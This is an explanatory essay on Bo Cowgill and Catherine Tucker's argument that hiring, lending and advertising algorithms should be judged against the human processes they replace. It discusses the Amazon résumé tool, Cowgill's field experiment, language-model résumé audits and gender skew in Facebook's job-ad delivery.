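# Bo Cowgill and Catherine Tucker on algorithmic bias and the human alternative

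## The two essays and the comparison they propose

Algorithmic bias is unfair treatment of a group of people, such as women or an ethnic minority, that results from a computer system's decisions or recommendations. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to price loans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems learn from records of earlier decisions and their results, and prejudice in the records can carry over into the software. Researchers usually look for bias in a system's data, code, or error rates for different groups. The economists Bo Cowgill and Catherine Tucker would instead judge an algorithm by how outcomes change when it replaces or informs the existing decision process. If an employer switches its algorithm off, somebody still has to read the applications, and that person may be more biased than the software was. They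 call this view "counterfactual", but "status quo comparison" is more exact because computer scientists use "counterfactual fairness" for something else.

Cowgill joined Columbia Business School in 2016 after thirteen years at Google. Tucker is a professor of management science at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Later papers cite their first essay, "Algorithmic Bias: A Counterfactual Perspective", as a working paper for a National Science Foundation workshop on trustworthy algorithms in December 2017. *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, a survey of nearly fifty pages dated 11 May 2019, gives the argument in full. It carries a note that they were preparing it for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which seems never to have published it. The CV Cowgill posted in May 2026 lists neither essay among his publications, papers under review or work in progress.

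### How economists define bias

Economists distinguish two reasons why a recruiter might favour men. In taste-based discrimination, the recruiter likes hiring men and will accept worse performance to do so. In statistical discrimination, the recruiter has no such preference but cannot see how good an applicant is, and so uses sex to guess at the qualities that matter. Better information about each applicant makes that guess less useful, which is one reason Cowgill and Tucker are hopeful about data. They do not think accuracy solves every problem. In a model Kenneth Arrow published in 1973, employers expect little of a group and hire few of its members, who then have less reason to acquire skills, so the low expectation becomes accurate.

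Cowgill and Tucker say that an algorithm can pick up bias from unrepresentative samples, mislabelled outcomes, feedback loops in which a prediction alters the result it was meant to predict, biased programmers, and spillovers between markets. An employer's sample can be unrepresentative, for example, because it has performance records only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels.

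Economists usually test for bias with a method that Gary Becker proposed in work going back to the 1950s. It compares the least qualified man an employer hires with the least qualified woman. An employer who dislikes hiring women will demand more of them, so the least qualified woman hired should outperform the least qualified man. If they perform equally, there is no bias. The test uses these marginal candidates, who are so close to the hiring cutoff that a change of method could alter their result, because averages can mislead. If one group's applicants are stronger overall, its hires will be better on average even under an even-handed rule.

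Marginal applicants are hard to identify when people make the decisions. A recruiter sorts applicants into a yes pile and a no pile, without ranking them within either. Researchers get around this by looking for decisions that depend partly on chance. If a bank assigns loan applications to examiners at random, the marginal applicants are those whose approval depends on drawing a lenient examiner. Marginal applicants are easier to identify when an algorithm is used, because it scores everyone and researchers can see who falls just above or below the cutoff. Cowgill and Tucker point out that a firm that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer human recruiters, because their bias is harder to measure.

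The Becker outcome test is also limited because it works only after the fact and needs an agreed measure of performance. Cowgill and Tucker mention a commercial health algorithm in which Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan found racial disparities, which arose because its designers had set it to predict the cost of care rather than health. The test result also doesn't depend on which variables go into a decision, so an employer can pass while relying heavily on an applicant's sex or fail without ever considering it.

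US regulators use a cruder measure, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, part of federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the most successful group passes a job test at a rate of 45%, every other group has to reach 36%. The rule doesn't take job performance into account, so a firm can pass it and fail Becker's test, or the reverse.

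Both are absolute tests, in which the firm's procedure passes or fails against a fixed standard. The firm doesn't learn whether the procedure it would otherwise use is better or worse.

### Changing the process and keeping the people

For Cowgill and Tucker this is a serious defect, because they expect nearly every method to fail. They quote the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who says that bias in machine learning is "the rule, not the exception", and they ask why human thinking should be any different. If all the available methods fail, a list of failures does not help anyone choose among them. It does not help the guilty firm much either. A firm that could predict performance perfectly would know whom to hire to comply, but a real firm may overshoot, or improve the position of women at the expense of some other group.

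For example, a hypothetical employer has 500 male and 500 female applicants and time for 100 interviews. Its recruiters would pick 80 men and 20 women, while an algorithm using the same applications would pick 70 men and 30 women.

| | Recruiters | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 80 of 500 (16%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Women interviewed | 20 of 500 (4%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Women's rate as a share of men's | 25% | 43% |
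| Four-fifths rule | Fail | Fail |

Neither method comes close to passing, which would require the employer to give at least 45 of its 100 interviews to women. But women get 30 interviews under the algorithm, compared with 20 under the other method. A regulator who knows only that the algorithm fails might make the employer withdraw it, and women would then get ten fewer interviews.

Becker's test could give the same result. Suppose the weakest man on the recruiters' list has a 30% chance of doing the job well and the weakest woman has a 60% chance. On the algorithm's list, the figures are 35% and 50%. Women face a higher bar under both methods, but the gap is half the size under the algorithm.

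Absolute tests can also approve an algorithm that leaves women worse off. If recruiters had been selecting 50 men and 50 women, an algorithm that selected 55 men and 45 women would still satisfy the four-fifths rule, since 45 is 82% of 55. Cowgill and Tucker find it odd that American law uses the causal phrase "disparate impact" but does not require anyone to compare a procedure's impact with that of an alternative.

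Counterfactual fairness also compares two worlds, but it changes the person. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to somebody if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They applied the idea to predictions of success in law school. If H(i) is the recruiters' decision about applicant i and A(i) is the algorithm's, the status quo comparison compares A(i) with H(i) for the same applicants, unchanged. Counterfactual fairness leaves out the recruiters and compares A(i) with A(i*), where i* is applicant i in a world in which i belonged to the other group.

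Cowgill and Tucker give several reasons, of varying strength, for a comparison that changes the process and keeps the person the same. They argue that counterfactual fairness is easy to evade because a programmer can leave sex out of the model, so that switching an applicant's sex changes nothing, while other variables still act as proxies for it. This is a fair objection to a regulator who only flips one entry in the data. It is weaker against Kusner and colleagues, who imagine a world in which the person had belonged to the other group and might have had different schooling and work history.

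It is harder to say whether anyone can describe that world, and the objection is strongest here. A causal estimate needs something that researchers could in principle vary, as an admissions lottery varies schooling. Nobody can randomise race, and it is unclear what doing so would mean, since a change early in life would also alter how teachers treated the child and so what the adult could do. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also suggest that social categories may not allow the kind of manipulation that a counterfactual requires. Even when researchers can manipulate a variable, there is still room for dispute. Education, for example, may well cause people to work better, but access to it is unequal.

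Some computer scientists go further and argue that employers should select only on characteristics that cause good performance. Cowgill and Tucker respond with the example of the rock band Van Halen, whose contracts demanded a bowl of M&Ms with no brown ones. The M&Ms had no effect on the concert, but if the band found a brown one, it knew the venue had not read its instructions, and it inspected the stage. Many useful facts about applicants, perhaps including many diplomas, may likewise signal a quality without causing it.

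The practical advantage of the status quo comparison is that a firm can actually change how it selects people. Researchers can compare the two methods only by studying the applicants on whom they disagree. In the invented case, the algorithm would admit at least ten women whom the recruiters would refuse, and the recruiters would admit at least ten men whom the algorithm would refuse. There may be many more, because the two lists of women need not overlap. The firm can interview some of these applicants at random and track how they do. Cowgill and Tucker imagine that it could then report that the new method finds people who are 5% more productive in their first quarter and raises the proportion of women. Nobody outside the firm needs to see the code. A programmer also can't change the result by swapping one variable for a close proxy if the same people get in.

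### The dispute over the human benchmark

Thirty women in a hundred is still a poor result, and some critics think that comparing software with people makes it too easy to be satisfied with such results. In August 2018 Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, responded to a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommended algorithms to firms that want less biased decisions. Thomas thought it more valuable to ask how to build better tools than to focus on the "least-terrible existing option". Cowgill and Tucker think the underlying worry is that engineers will do slightly better than the recruiters, be praised for it and stop improving their software.

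Their reply rests on the costs of software. A firm has to pay for data, staff and new working practices before the first version of an algorithm screens any applicants, and it would hardly spend that much for a trivial gain. A second version costs much less, and the firm can use the same investment again to reduce bias further. They say the temptation to stop early is strongest before a firm invests in an algorithm, when it can run a diversity course that has little effect and take the credit. They add that less bias means better hires, fewer lawsuits and perhaps a better reputation.

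This shows that improvement is affordable, but not that firms will want it. Cowgill and Tucker hold that reducing bias is profitable, but they concede that other conceptions of fairness are not. In the invented case, the employer gains from interviewing ten overlooked women if they are better than the ten men they replace. It gains nothing from raising the total to 45 women if the next fifteen are weaker than the men they would replace. The cost argument therefore stops applying at about the point where Becker's test is satisfied, which may be well short of what Thomas had in mind.

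Amazon is an awkward case for the reply as well. By the essay's own account, the company had built a résumé-screening tool and had world-class engineers, yet it dropped the tool when it could have repaired it. Cowgill and Tucker blame the rhetoric around algorithmic fairness and the prospect of lawsuits. They may be right, but if so, the low cost of upgrading an algorithm was not enough to get Amazon to do it.

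Narayanan, whom Cowgill and Tucker quote with approval, has since reached a less encouraging conclusion. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) reviews a decade of scandals and finds only a few in which a company or government adequately dealt with a discriminatory tool, such as Facebook's changes to its advertising system and a British police force's changes to a risk-scoring tool. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. His evidence is incomplete, because a firm that quietly fixed its software would not make the news. Still, as far as outsiders can tell, pressure has done more than low upgrade costs to get discriminatory tools fixed.

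The status quo comparison is still viable despite these objections. Cowgill and Tucker claim only that human decisions are a reasonable starting point for evaluating an algorithm, and they also allow comparisons with an earlier algorithm. A regulator could compare an algorithm's second version with its first, or either version with a competitor's product. But someone has to require these later comparisons. This becomes more important over time, because a firm that has not used recruiters for five years no longer has human decisions to compare with its algorithm's.

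### Which outcome to compare

A comparison also needs an outcome to measure, and the choice of outcome can reverse the answer. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2017), Andreas Fuster and co-authors modelled what happens to mortgage lending when lenders replace simpler statistical methods with machine learning. Cowgill and Tucker report that the newer models predicted default better, slightly increased the share of borrowers who were offered credit, and slightly reduced the differences in approval between groups. But the gap in interest rates between white and non-white borrowers widened. The wider gap may reflect real differences in the risk of default, in which case it is not bias in Becker's sense, though Cowgill and Tucker accept that it could be troubling for other reasons.

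The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy thinks that his profession tends to settle such questions in favour of whoever makes the decision. His paper *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) sets out a simple model in which an employer pays a wage w and uses an applicant's features x to predict a contribution to profit m(x). The employer makes the most money by hiring everyone whose m(x) is greater than w. It loses money if it turns away applicants from one group while hiring applicants with a lower m(x) from another. Becker's test and most of the tests derived from it detect that loss, so they treat an employer as "fair" when its hiring maximises its profit.

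Kasy illustrates the result with an invented firm whose algorithm passes over two black employees for promotion. The algorithm has predicted that one is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that the other is more likely to have elderly relatives to look after. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased, because it maximises profit as the firm intended.

Kasy would ask how the decision affects the people subject to it. Each applicant's welfare depends on whether they are hired, so a decision rule produces a distribution of welfare across the whole population. Society can give extra weight to those who are worse off. This seems to me a decisive objection to treating Becker's test as a full account of fairness.

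It weakens the status quo comparison much less, which has the same causal form in that it examines what happens to people when the rule changes. *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 article, similarly calls for a counterfactual analysis of effects on individuals' well-being.

Cowgill and Tucker concede that the choice of objective may be highly subjective and that society may have aims besides removing bias, but they mostly describe results as an employer would, in terms of productivity and the make-up of the workforce. Someone persuaded by Kasy could run the same experiment on the disputed candidates and also track the incomes of those who lost out.

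Narayanan objects instead that a search for disparities can miss whether a system is legitimate at all. His example is COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Even if ProPublica had found no such gap, it would still be an open question whether the state may lock people up before trial for crimes they might commit, or based on a score they can barely understand or challenge. Comparing the software with judges does not answer that question, because the same objection applies to a judge who detains people on a hunch about their future.

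The status quo comparison holds up somewhat better against this criticism in hiring. Narayanan complains that vendors advertise their bias audits while no independent party checks whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, the same recording scored much higher after they added a bookshelf to the background. An experiment that followed disputed candidates into the job would expose a tool like that. It would not measure what Narayanan regards as the main harm, the indignity of having to perform for a machine.

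Even a careful comparison of judges with software can leave out the question of how many people should be in jail. Such studies typically find that an algorithm could reduce either crime or detention without increasing the other. Narayanan does not dispute this, but he also cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify the people who pose such a risk. If they are right, an algorithm could outperform every judge in a county and still not provide a good reason to detain the people it flags.

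## Résumé screening: Amazon's abandoned tool and a field experiment

The best-known example of a biased hiring algorithm is a tool that Amazon built and then dropped. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters, citing five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

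By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the models neutral to these terms but could not be sure they would not disadvantage women in some other way. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

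Cowgill and Tucker believe they were the first to doubt this story publicly. They mainly object that it does not show how the tool's choices differed from those of Amazon's recruiters. If the recruiters penalised women more heavily than the tool did, using the tool would have helped women.

They also question what the penalties mean. A statistical model often scores each college relative to a baseline college that the engineer has left out. If the baseline is a very strong college, nearly every other college gets a negative score. Dastin's sources mentioned two of the 47 women's colleges in the United States and Canada, and the story does not give the scores of any others. Cowgill and Tucker would also want to know whether the captain of a men's chess club lost as many points.

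The point about colleges is sound, but the point about chess is weaker, because few men write "men's chess club" on a résumé. If the tool scored the captain of a women's chess club lower than the captain of a chess club, it put women at a disadvantage whatever baseline the engineers chose.

The main objection still holds, but it does not vindicate the tool. Nobody has published the tool's selections alongside the recruiters', so there is no more evidence that women would have done better under it than that they would have done worse. Dastin's sources also gave a simpler reason for the shutdown, that the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. If so, Amazon had good reason to drop it even without the bias. That makes it a poor example of a useful algorithm abandoned because of fairness rhetoric and fear of lawsuits, which is how Cowgill and Tucker present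 it.

### Two faults in hiring records

Hiring records can be misleading training data in at least two ways. One is selective labels. Suppose an employer hires only people with high test scores because it thinks they make good employees. Its records don't show how people with low scores would have performed, so an algorithm trained on those records can't learn that some would have been excellent. This is true even if the employer is right about test scores in general.

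The other fault, mislabelled outcomes, affects people who do get hired. If a supervisor dislikes women and rates a capable woman poorly, the records show her as a weak employee, and the algorithm will mark down applicants who resemble her.

### How inconsistent recruiters can help

An algorithm trained on biased records can be less biased than the people who produced them. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, attributes this to inconsistent human judgement. A recruiter who usually rejects graduates of little-known colleges may let one through when in a good mood, or the application may reach a more lenient colleague. Each exception is a small accidental experiment, because the firm learns how someone it would normally reject does at interview.

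In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. The type 1 applicant passes with probability p₁ and the type 0 applicant with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen person passes, but also gets a private satisfaction b from choosing type 0. A random shock η represents mood and other irrelevant influences. The recruiter chooses type 1 when

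r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

Let q be the proportion of rounds in which this happens, which Cowgill assumes is at most half. The firm records only who received an offer. Type 1 applicants receive one in q·p₁ of the rounds, and type 0 applicants in (1 − q)·p₀. The algorithm compares these two figures and from then on always chooses the type with the higher figure.

For example, suppose graduates of little-known colleges pass 60% of their interviews and graduates of famous colleges pass 30%. The table shows the results over 100 rounds with three different recruiters.

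| | Consistent recruiter | Slightly inconsistent | Very inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known graduates interviewed | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Offers to little-known graduates | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Offers to famous-college graduates | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Total offers | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Type the algorithm then chooses | Famous | Famous | Little-known |
| Offers in the next 100 rounds | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The consistent recruiter's decisions give the algorithm no evidence against the bias, so it copies the bias. The slightly inconsistent recruiter lapses too rarely to change the algorithm's estimate, and the algorithm makes things worse by eliminating the lapses, which were the only way little-known graduates got in. The very inconsistent recruiter provides enough evidence to reverse the bias. This happens when q is greater than p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is one third here. If the pass rates were 90% and 10%,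 the threshold would be one tenth, so a more serious mistake takes less inconsistency to correct.

With a list of who the slightly inconsistent recruiter interviewed, an engineer could divide 12 offers by 20 interviews and see that little-known graduates pass 60% of the time. Cowgill assumes that engineers do not do this, and those at the firm in his field experiment did not. The recruiter's lapses also have to be random. If the recruiter makes exceptions only for people with glowing recommendations, their results will make the rest of the group look better than it is.

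Cowgill warns that an algorithm of this kind is unlikely to remove bias completely. Even with the very inconsistent recruiter, little-known graduates receive only a third more offers than the others, although they are twice as likely to pass. The algorithm correctly prefers them but still underrates them, which would matter if they had to compete with a third type. The ratio of offers would match the ratio of pass rates only if the recruiter chose at random, which firms do not hire recruiters to do.

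He also warns against assuming that experts provide the best training data. He cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but also more biased towards their own specialities. Experts may therefore choose better candidates than novices would, while an algorithm trained on their decisions may be worse than one trained on novices' decisions. Engineers may not notice, because an algorithm that copies consistent decisions fits the historical data very well.

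If interviewers mark down applicants of one race or sex severely enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview will correct the records. Recruiters may also be inconsistent about grades or college subjects but too consistent about race or sex for an algorithm to learn to choose better than they do.

### Cowgill's field experiment

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) pairs the same model with a field experiment he first reported in 2017. The experiment took place at a multinational company that was hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict who would receive an offer. The algorithm used only the contents of the résumé, such as education, work history, skills and word choice, and generally left out names and demographic data.

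About 40,000 people applied over roughly a year, and the algorithm estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly assigned half of these 800 to get an interview automatically. Recruiters decided about the other half in the usual way, as they did for everyone the algorithm had rejected. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, and the company's database attributed the automatic choices to a recruiter.

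Recruiters chose to interview about 50% of the approved candidates left to their judgment. In the automatic group, about 80% were interviewed, and the rest withdrew, usually because they had taken another job. The 30-percentage-point difference represents candidates whom the algorithm approved but recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill can calculate their success rate by dividing the extra offers in the automatic group by the extra interviews.

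About 37% of these overlooked candidates received an offer after interviewing, and about 87% of those accepted. If each group had 400 people, that would mean 120 extra interviews, 44 offers and 39 hires, so the findings about job performance are based on few people. Those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. This is a crude measure, since a good programmer may need fewer lines, although the company reviews all code and does not reward volume. Interviewers rated the algorithm's candidates about the same as the recruiters' for general aptitude but higher for cultural fit and leadership, which many people would expect software to judge badly.

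The comparison with the recruiters' own choices is less complete. Cowgill reports that the overlooked candidates were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters liked. He says that for most purposes the relevant comparison is with candidates whom only the recruiters liked, but his draft has "X%" in place of that figure. He also reports that the overlooked candidates were more likely to accept offers, by 18% in the abstract, about 15% in the body of the paper, and 15 percentage points in the 2019 essay with Tucker. Cowgill's November 2023 CV still lists the study as a working paper, and his May 2026 CV does not include it among his publications or papers under review.

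The people who gained were mostly unconventional candidates, such as graduates of non-elite colleges and applicants with no referral or previous experience. Cowgill says that women and racial minorities gained too. He also says in his introduction that the effects were strongest for candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past, as his model predicts. The draft has only headings where the results for both claims should be. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an algorithm can find good candidates whom recruiters miss than that his model explains why.

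It also gives a real example of the problem with the Amazon story. The algorithm appeared to mark applicants down for attending a non-elite college, yet graduates of those colleges gained disproportionately from it, because the recruiters had marked them down even more. Someone who inspected only the algorithm's weights would have concluded that it harmed them. Conversely, if a lender's algorithm favours a minority group, but less than its loan officers did, members of that group will get fewer loans.

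### Why the overlooked candidates had fewer offers

The overlooked candidates were 12 percentage points less likely to show evidence of a rival offer when they negotiated, even though programmers were so scarce that employers were lobbying Congress for more visas. Cowgill and Tucker infer that other employers had overlooked these candidates too. If most recruiters favour the same colleges and previous employers, a good programmer without those credentials will get fewer offers and is more likely to accept one.

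A better algorithm would not always have this effect. If every firm wanted the same people, a better algorithm would pick candidates whom other firms were also pursuing. The candidates the algorithm ranked highly were, on the whole, less likely than other applicants to accept an offer, though the overlooked candidates were an exception.

The company did not adjust pay much in response to rival offers, so the overlooked candidates earned the same as their colleagues. At a firm that matches rival offers, they would probably earn less than colleagues who had such offers. Hiring them could then widen the pay gap within the firm but narrow it among all job seekers, since some of these candidates would otherwise have had no job in the industry.

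These results come from one employer, one occupation and one location. Like many employers of programmers, the company had no fixed number of vacancies. It made an offer to anyone who passed, and the experiment added interviews without taking any away. At a firm with ten vacancies, each overlooked candidate who got a job would displace someone else, and the experiment does not show who that would be.

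### Later tests

A later comparison with human recruiters had less encouraging results on race. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the firm's recruiters with two algorithms. The first, a standard one, picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired.

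The second also scores applicants higher when its predictions about them are less certain. Suppose it predicts a 20% chance for each of two applicants. It has data on many people like the first, whose true chance is unlikely to be above 22%, but on few like the second, whose chance could be as high as 35%. It picks the second applicant and uses the result to improve its later predictions. Cowgill's inconsistent recruiters also generate this kind of information, but by accident.

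| | Recruiters | Standard algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Proportion of those selected who are hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms selected a higher proportion of women than the recruiters did. But the standard algorithm, which was the best at finding people the firm would hire, more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates. Cowgill's model predicts this kind of result when recruiters are biased and too consistent, although there may be other explanations. The result shows that algorithms trained on past hiring do not always make selection more diverse.

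These are estimates from past records, and the firm did not use either algorithm to select anyone. Li and colleagues had to infer how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done, mostly from the results of similar people. As a check, they used the firm's random assignment of applications to stricter and more lenient screeners. Among marginal candidates, those the exploring algorithm scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

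In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied interviews rather than résumés. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI's shortlists had over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' and over 7 points more candidates from under-represented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic people. Men, White applicants and Asian applicants did better with the recruiters. The AI's scores predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, the kind of inconsistency that Cowgill's model relies on.

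The way the firm collects the interviews can undo some of this gain. Many employers that use such tools ask applicants to record their answers alone. Avery and colleagues found that this reduced the proportion of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. A firm that compared only the scores would miss the women who had already dropped out. By contrast, an earlier field experiment by Avery and co-authors found a smaller gender gap in completed applications when AI assessed the applicants, so the effect may depend on what applicants have to do.

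In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and three co-authors report having five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés. They assigned qualifications at random and used names to suggest the applicant's race and sex. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men lower than white men. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a pass mark of 80 out of 100, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

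No recruiters scored the same résumés, so the audit does not compare the scores with the status quo. A 1.4-point penalty could be an improvement for Black men at a firm whose recruiters discriminate heavily against them, but a setback at a firm whose recruiters do not.

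## Science-job advertisements and the Wal-Mart lawsuit: competition and incentives

A hiring algorithm can select only from people who apply, and many people first hear of a job through an online advertisement that another algorithm selected for them. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied how often such an algorithm showed an advertisement to men and to women. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which advertised on Facebook in 191 countries. The advertisement had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers", and it targeted both men and women over 18. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men accounted for 45% more views than women.

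Cowgill and Tucker rely on this study but describe it in two different ways. In one description, it consists of separate campaigns for men and women, but the published paper reports a single campaign in each country, open to both.

Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%), so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. National culture did not explain the gap in the number of people reached. The gap in total views, which include repeat showings, was smaller in countries where more girls went to secondary school but larger in countries where more women had jobs.

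### Why the same bid reached fewer women

Lambrecht and Tucker think the ad reached fewer women mainly because other advertisers pay more to reach them. Each time someone loads a page, the platform instantly auctions the advertising space. Suppose the careers website bids 80 cents to reach any adult, and the winner pays the highest losing bid. For a man, the best rival bid is 60 cents, so the website wins and pays 60 cents. If a cosmetics company bids $1.10 for half of the women, the website loses those auctions. It then reaches every man but only half of the women, even though it bid the same amount for everyone and nobody set out to exclude women.

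The example also shows how women could cost more even though the website paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes. Advertisers pay only for the auctions they win. In the example, the website lost all the expensive auctions, so the 50 women also cost 60 cents each.

To check the price difference directly, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers. The bids were on average about five cents higher for women, and the gap was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. Data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, which may explain the higher price.

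They then ran similar advertisements in the United States on three other platforms.

| | Views by men | Views by women |
|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | 38,000 | 26,817 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 |

The gap was by far the largest on Instagram, but men also clicked about twice as often as women there, so a difference in interest may have contributed. Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auctions, and they call their evidence about rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive".

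Cowgill and Tucker call this effect a spillover, because demand for cosmetics changes who hears about engineering careers. They use it to argue that someone who reads an algorithm's code can still miss the source of a disparity, since the code in this case would have shown only a program for finding cheap views.

### The cost of correcting the gap

An advertiser could reach more women by bidding more for them. In the example, a bid of $1.20 would reach all 100 women at an average price of 85 cents. But when Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the advertisement because it does not let employers exclude either sex. A rule against discrimination therefore stopped the advertiser from correcting an imbalance. Cowgill and Tucker add that spending more to recruit women than men would also raise a question of fairness.

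Cowgill and Tucker overlook that the advertiser could also bid $1.20 for everyone. It would still pay 60 cents for each man and would now win the auctions for women too, although its total bill would rise from $90 to $145. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found a similar pattern on Facebook. When they ran the same advertisement with daily budgets between $1 and $50, the audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. An advertiser with enough money can reach more women without targeting them, but a small charity may not be able to afford it.

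*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) tested separate budgets for men and women where the rules allow them. A US state agency was using Google to advertise help for people starting businesses. Because these were not job advertisements, the agency could target them by sex. In its campaign to maximise clicks, men received 55% of the views among users whose sex Google had inferred. Splitting the budget equally between men and women reduced men's share to about 52% but raised the price per view. The shares remained unequal because views by women cost more than views by men. A cheaper version that also included users of unknown sex hardly changed the original 55% share.

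Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could offer to balance an advertisement's audience. Facebook's owner, Meta, has since built such a system for housing, job and credit advertisements, after the US housing department sued it. But somebody has to pay for the more expensive views, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) cites simulations in which such corrections can "level down", making one group worse off without helping the other, unless the platform shares the cost.

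### The platform's own predictions

Rival bids cannot explain all of the skew. Ali and colleagues also ran advertisements for different jobs with the same target audience and budget. The audience for lumber jobs was as much as 90% male, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female. If the only cause were that women are more expensive to advertise to, both advertisements should have reached mostly men.

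Facebook's auction also factors in a prediction of each user's interest in an ad. To test whether these predictions came from users' reactions, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered them to different audiences, apparently because its software had classified the images automatically and predicted who would like them.

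The explanation of the STEM study is incomplete because Lambrecht and Tucker knew how often women clicked, but not how often Facebook predicted they would. If the software wrongly predicted that women would ignore an advertisement about science, it would have shown it to fewer of them even if advertising to men and women had cost the same. Both mechanisms probably contributed, but nobody outside Facebook can say how much each did.

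The difference affects who is responsible. The cosmetics company's bid is an ordinary commercial decision, whereas a prediction that women do not want to be mechanics comes from the platform's own system. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements indirectly discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion that October. Both cases followed tests by the campaign group Global Witness, and neither decision is legally binding.

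Neither Lambrecht and Tucker nor Ali and colleagues compared Facebook with the places where employers would otherwise advertise, so none of this shows that Facebook is worse. An engineering magazine, for example, might reach even fewer women.

### When reducing bias pays

Economists since Becker have hoped that competition would reduce discrimination. If prejudiced employers turn away good women, a rival can hire them cheaply and make more money. Cowgill and Tucker extend this argument to algorithms. A firm that predicts performance more accurately will hire better people, whether or not it cares about fairness. They think the usual obstacles are a lack of data, expertise or awareness, and that firms will reduce bias if regulators and software vendors make it easy. Cowgill's experiment fits this account, since the company gained by hiring overlooked programmers.

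The STEM advertisement does not fit Becker's argument. His argument depends on the excluded group being cheap to hire, but here women were more expensive to reach. An advertiser that buys the cheapest clicks is not making a mistake that a competitor could exploit. Equal access to information about jobs seems to be a kind of fairness that the profit motive does not encourage. Cowgill and Tucker also note that a firm that finds a profitable way to reduce bias has little reason to share it with competitors.

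### Wal-Mart v. Dukes and the risk of a single standard

Even when a less biased method would be profitable, the risk of lawsuits may deter a firm from using it. Cowgill and Tucker illustrate this with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in which some 1.6 million women tried to sue the retailer together over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left many of these decisions to local managers. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the women could not proceed as a class, partly because they had not identified a common policy that would explain why each of them had lost out on pay or promotion. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

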